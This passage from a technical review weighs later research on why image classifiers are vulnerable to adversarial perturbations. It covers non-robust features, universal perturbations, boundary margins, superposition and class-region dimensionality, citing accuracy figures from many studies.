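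On ten broad ImageNet classes, the new network reached 23.2 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 74.5 percent for ordinary perturbations, which differ from image to image. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 23.3 and 64.3 percent. Guessing would give 10 percent in both cases. Leakage of robust features does not explain all of the accuracy above chance, because a version with fixed wrong labels still reached 19.1 percent. Accuracy also fell as Park and colleagues made each pattern work on more images, from 74.5 percent for one image to 34.3 percent for 16 and 19.1 percent for 256.

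Training on shared patterns should have worked much better if they contained most of the useful non-robust information. The translation therefore seems to hold only in a weak sense. Universal patterns carry some class information, but most of what a network can learn from ordinary perturbations is in the parts that depend on the image.

This is less damaging to the 2018 results than it may seem, because Park and colleagues made their patterns differently. They searched for a single pattern that pushes many images towards a target class, whereas the 2018 subspaces combine many directions. A photograph projected onto a subspace keeps its own mixture of components, in varying amounts and with either sign. A universal perturbation adds the same mixture to every image, and a new network can learn to detect that mixture without learning much about real birds or trucks. Using more distinct patterns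 helped only marginally, but the patterns for a given class tended to look alike. A closer test would be to relabel images using perturbations confined to the curved subspaces.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) compared a network's class scores for an image, a perturbation, and the sum of the two. With a universal perturbation aimed at one class, the scores for the sum closely followed those for the perturbation alone and were almost unrelated to those for the image. With a perturbation made for one image, the perturbation alone behaved like noise. Together with the low figures, these results show that a network can rely heavily on universal patterns, which most resemble the 2018 directions, even though those patterns carry little class information that a new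 network can learn.

### How useful the features are

Li and colleagues questioned whether non-robust features should be called useful at all. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three used no labels and trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in hidden patches, or remove added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's learned features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from normal images.

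In the worst of the four cases, the robust version kept 79.1% of normal accuracy and the non-robust version 30.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. These features are still useful by the 2019 definition, which requires only correlation with the label. But the result weakens the suggestion that they are general properties of the images, like fur or ears.

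Springer and colleagues offer a more favourable interpretation, that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a cat's whiskers. They took networks trained on relabelled images with fixed targets and tested them on robustified images, where only robust features should help. On nine ImageNet classes, accuracy was 22 to 24 percent, about twice chance. On CIFAR-10 it was only 11 to 14 percent, so the evidence there is weak.

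The basic finding extends to medical images. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-target experiment on five datasets and scored well above chance on all of them, including 59.24 percent on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11 percent. They did not run the fixed-target version, so leakage may account for some of this. Adversarial training, which discourages non-robust features, lowered accuracy on the tissue slides from 88.55 to 76.08 percent. But the features that helped on clean images hurt when the test images were degraded with blur, noise and similar non-adversarial corruptions, where the normal network scored 24.89 percent and the adversarially trained one 45.78 percent.

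Non-robust features can also mislead on unaltered images, because usefulness is an average. In the table above, a feature with usefulness 0.3 points to the wrong class on 38 percent of clean images. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among 50,000 ImageNet images. A normal ResNet-50 mislabelled 2,140 images that an adversarially trained one got right, while the reverse happened for 5,002. Filtering out fine detail corrected the normal network on 31.8 percent of the 2,140. Some recovery is expected, since the network had mislabelled all of these images and no change could lower its accuracy on them. But the same kind of filtering sharply lowered its accuracy on the 5,002, which suggests that fine detail supports many of its correct answers as well as some of its mistakes.

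These misleading patterns differ from the directions that Jetley and colleagues found in 2018, whose effect hardly depends on the image they are added to. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted the fine detail of a mislabelled image into another image, the network gave the second image the same wrong label in only 0.17 percent of cases. The shared directions can therefore be only part of what makes a network's features fragile.

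## What later work supports and what it disputes

The 2018 experiments used networks that were already trained, so they could not show whether class information in the data makes a direction vulnerable. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) by changing the training data and measuring how the decision boundary moved.

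### Moving the boundary by changing the data

They measured the margin, which is the length of the shortest perturbation that changes the label when DeepFool searches only within a chosen set of directions. They began with 10,000 artificial points in a 100-dimensional space. The two classes differed along one direction, and random noise filled the other 99. A network with ten hidden layers learned to classify new points perfectly.

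The median margin was 2.5 along the informative direction and 102 in a random three-dimensional subspace at right angles to it. The network had become almost insensitive to any small set of noise directions. But when DeepFool could combine all 99 noise directions, the median margin was only 12.4, about five times the margin along the informative direction.

Nobody knows the informative directions of photographs in advance, so Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues sorted directions by spatial frequency. Low-frequency patterns change slowly across an image, while high-frequency patterns are fine stripes and checks. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. To test whether this was only a property of convolutional networks, they swapped low and high frequencies in every training image and trained new networks. The margins largely swapped too, though not exactly.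 CIFAR-10 gave no clear result because its margins were similar at all frequencies before the swap.

This is the strongest later support for the 2018 claim, because it shows that moving the class information moves the vulnerability. But a network may also fail to use a direction that carries class information. In another artificial dataset, the classes lay on either side of a midpoint along one direction and formed alternating bands, 10 units apart, along a second. When the classes were less than 0.2 from the midpoint, the network used the bands and barely used the first direction, although that direction alone could have separated the classes perfectly. Once the distance passed 0.5, the network switched abruptly to the first direction.

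### What it costs to give up directions

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues also removed the higher frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping a quarter of the frequency components, and trained a network on the filtered images. Its margins at high frequencies grew, so attackers could no longer easily use those directions. It scored 89.67 percent on ordinary test images, about 3 points lower than after normal training. A normally trained network scored only 27.45 percent on filtered images.

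The 27.45 percent reflects how heavily the trained network depended on fine patterns. The loss of 3 points is closer to how much a network needs those patterns when it can learn to do without them. The 2018 downsampling test did not show how large the loss would be after retraining. However, the retrained network still has to place its boundary among the low frequencies, where an attacker can look for it.

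Adversarial training is meant to make a network robust in every direction at once. In the 2019 experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, an adversarially trained network scored 70.90 percent under attack at perturbation length 0.5 and 90.83 percent on clean CIFAR-10 images, compared with 95.25 percent on clean images after normal training. Results have since improved a great deal. In *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares robust networks with ordinary ones, MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 scores 87.28 percent under attack at the same perturbation length and 95.51 percent on clean images, slightly higher than the ordinary network of 2019.

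Ordinary networks have improved too, and the reference network in *VanillaBench* scores 99.44 percent. The gap in clean accuracy is now 3.9 points, compared with 4.4 in 2019. Differences in design could account for some of this gap, but adversarial training still lowered clean accuracy substantially when the networks compared had the same design.

A harder test, also common, lets attackers change every pixel value by up to 8/255. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues report that adversarial training raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on this test from 0.7 to 61.6 percent but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 94.1 to 87.8 percent.

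Part of this loss of accuracy may come from giving up useful directions. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that adversarial training increased margins most at high frequencies, even though the perturbations used in training on CIFAR-10 were mostly low-frequency. The robust CIFAR-10 network did not use high-frequency features that the ordinary network used. In their dataset of bands, moving the training points slightly along one direction can change whether a network uses another, which shows how this can happen.

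### Vulnerability where the data are empty

A network can also be vulnerable along directions that carry no class information. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) proved in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* that such directions arise in a simple kind of network when all the training images lie in a flat subspace, so that every image has a component of exactly zero along the directions perpendicular to that subspace.

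Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, and each training step changes its weights by adding multiples of training images. If no training image has a component along some direction, training can't change the weights along that direction. Those weights keep their random starting values, so the network's score still changes when an input is changed along that direction.

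If ℓ of the d directions are empty and k of the m neurons are active for a given image, then with high probability the gradient of the score within the empty directions has length at least √(kℓ/(2md)). When half of the directions are empty and half of the neurons are active, this lower bound is about 0.35 for any d. The length of an image grows with √d, so the perturbation needed to change the label can become very small relative to the image.

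Melamed and colleagues also proved that such a perturbation exists if the empty directions sufficiently outnumber the neurons. A single pattern, with its sign and size adjusted, works for many images. A universal perturbation can therefore lie entirely in directions that carry no information about the classes.

This is compatible with the result from the 100-dimensional dataset. In that dataset, noise filled the uninformative directions, and a network that responded strongly to the noise would have made mistakes, so training tended to reduce the response. Training does not have this effect in empty directions, because a strong response there causes no mistakes on the training data.

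The filtered CIFAR-10 images are a harder case, because their high frequencies were empty and the margins there still grew. Even a network first trained on normal images lost its sensitivity to high frequencies after a few more rounds of training on filtered ones. This is probably because the theorem concerns neurons with a separate weight for every pixel value, while a convolutional network reuses small filters across the whole image, so changing a filter to suit low frequencies also changes its response to high ones. The margins also grew only relative to those of a network that had learned to use high frequencies, and a smaller random sensitivity could have remained.

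The theorem shows that vulnerability without class information is possible, but not how common it is in practical networks. It covers only two-layer networks in which just the first layer learns. Smaller starting weights and L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, both reduce the effect. Real photographs fit the assumption of empty directions only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions contain 95 percent of the variance, and the others contain the remaining 5 percent.

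*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed a similar account for deep networks, starting from the same thin sheet of natural images as Tanay and Griffin. They argue that the decision boundary moves close to the whole sheet early in training. Training then makes shallow dimples in the boundary, so that it passes on one side of the cat images and on the other side of the dog images. A short step off the sheet is then enough to cross the boundary.

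On this account, accuracy and robustness conflict because shallow dimples are easy to make. Moving the boundary farther from the images would require deeper dimples with sharper bends between neighbouring images, which are harder to learn. Accuracy falls because of the boundary's shape, even if the network keeps all its useful features.

To test the model, Shamir and colleagues approximated the sheet with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Attacks restricted to directions off the sheet needed only slightly larger perturbations than unrestricted attacks. Attacks along the sheet needed much larger ones, which often changed the image in ways a person could make sense of, such as reshaping a plane's wings to look like a bird's.

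These results show that short perturbations mostly leave the approximate sheet, but the directions off it may still carry class information. Autoencoders tend to discard fine detail, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks use fine detail to classify CIFAR-10 images. The off-sheet directions may therefore include many non-robust features. Shamir and colleagues themselves associate these directions with non-robust features and call their account complementary to that of Ilyas and colleagues.

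### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran's perturbations are a more direct counterexample, because a new network learns nothing useful from them. He made them by searching for perturbations that fool one network but not other networks with the same design and training data. When Crawford and colleagues repeated his test, the new network reached 11.3 percent accuracy with random targets and 7.8 percent with fixed ones, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Ordinary perturbations gave 62.0 and 33.4 percent. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such perturbations exist and that non-robust features need not be the only cause of vulnerability.

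Crawford and colleagues then estimated how often ordinary attacks produce such adversarial bugs. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. For each successful attack, they divided the change the perturbation caused in the copies' average output by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies also respond as if the class had changed, while a score near 0 means the weakness is specific to the attacked network.

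The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. It compares ordinary training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly.

| Largest change per pixel value | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Scores below 0.10, ordinary | Robust accuracy, SAM | Scores below 0.10, SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
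| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest successful attacks exploited bugs, and almost none of the largest did. SAM removed many of the bugs, but the average perturbation needed to change features that the copies shared stayed at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. Bugs and shared features respond to different remedies, which is good evidence that they are separate weaknesses.

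Bugs may persist at larger sizes despite the falling shares. The attack keeps raising the target's score within its limit, so with a larger limit it also changes shared features, even if a small bug would have been enough to change the label. The score also measures agreement between copies, which is not quite the same as class information in the data. Still, the empty directions of Melamed and colleagues would probably count as bugs, since they depend on each network's random starting weights.

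These results limit how far the 2018 claim applies to individual images. DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbations, which are the most likely to exploit bugs. The subspaces of Jetley and colleagues are less affected by this problem, because they combine results from many images and helped the network label unseen ones.

### Features that share too few dimensions

More recent explanations concern the network's internal representations. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap. This works well if most features are absent from most images, because the few that are present interfere with one another only slightly. An attacker can increase this interference by activating many overlapping features at once.

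Suppose the direction for "whiskers" overlaps with those of 800 other features, each with a cosine of 0.1 or -0.1. If ten of these features are present at strength 1, with mixed signs, they typically shift the network's reading of "whiskers" by about 0.3. If an attacker can adjust all the features independently, the reading can change by up to √(1 + 800 × 0.1²) = 3 per unit of perturbation length, compared with 1 if there were no overlap. Eight-ninths of the squared length of the perturbation that produces this largest change goes into features other than "whiskers", which may be why adversarial perturbations look like noise.

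Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks represented more of them and generally became more vulnerable. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

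The evidence from ResNet18, a practical network, is indirect. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks' features overlap less. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet18, so they could not measure how much of the network's vulnerability is caused by superposition.

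Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived the best attack on a simple linear network. A matrix W maps the input x to a smaller hidden layer, and the score for each class c is the dot product of that layer with a vector w_c. To move an input from class j to class k, an attacker raises (w_k - w_j)·Wx. For a fixed length, the best perturbation is therefore proportional to Wᵀ(w_k - w_j).

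This is the same rule as for any linear classifier, because W and the class vectors together act as a single list of weights. Superposition adds a reason why those weights include irrelevant inputs. In the trained networks, the inputs that count as evidence for class i change in proportion to w_i·(w_k - w_j). If the class vectors are at right angles to each other, this dot product is zero for every class except j and k.

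A small example with three classes and two hidden dimensions shows the effect. Let the vectors be (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (-0.6, 0.8) for truck, and let each piece of evidence enter the hidden layer along the vector for its own class. An input with cat evidence 1 and dog evidence 0.5 has a cat score of 1 and a dog score of 0.5. Adding 0.4 of truck evidence changes these scores to 0.76 and 0.82, so the label becomes "dog". The input still contains more evidence for cat than for any other class, and the attacker has added no dog evidence.

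Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on an artificial task of this kind, in which the correct label is always the class with the most evidence. The attacks closely matched the formula, with an average cosine of 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. This is not very surprising, since the formula describes linear networks and these networks were linear. In a more informative comparison, the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, which removed the overlap, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded while leaving the correct label unchanged.

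They also trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier, with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared the overlaps between class vectors with how the perturbation changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions but only 0.16 when it had 10, one for each class. The network with the 2-dimensional layer was only 58.7 percent accurate. Overlap between classes seems to explain little about attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier with enough dimensions for its classes, though features in earlier layers may still overlap. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as a "sufficient (though not necessary)" condition for vulnerability.

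The superposition explanation keeps the link between attacks and what the network relies on, because the attack formula contains the same vectors that produce the class scores, but it gives a different reason for the link. Truck evidence helps the network recognise trucks, and it affects the choice between cat and dog only because the three vectors share two dimensions. The same feature could be robust in a network where it had a separate direction. Gorton and Lewis suggest that robustness may lower accuracy because a network with less overlap can represent fewer features. If so, a larger network might lose less accuracy.

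Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connected this account to non-robust features. He gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made it drop exactly the 70 weak ones. However, the strong features were 30 times as large, and the loss was the squared error in reconstructing the features. Ignoring a weak feature therefore added about 900 times less to the loss than ignoring a strong one, so the exact split may be largely due to the chosen sizes.

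### Class regions that fill image space

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) attribute vulnerability to the size of the regions that networks assign to each class. They estimated that the images an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently labels "cat" vary along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions of image space, compared with about 10 for real cat photographs. A region that fills nearly all of image space is close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks had about 250.

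The measurement method probably accounts for some of this correlation. Salvatore and colleagues sampled each region by starting from random noise and changing it until the network was confident of the class. If a network is easy to fool, the noise needs little change, so the samples stay almost as varied as the noise itself. The dimension count may therefore partly reflect vulnerability as well as explain it. High-dimensional class regions are also compatible with the 2018 claim. A linear classifier that uses only one direction gives each class a region with the full number of dimensions, because it ignores every other direction.
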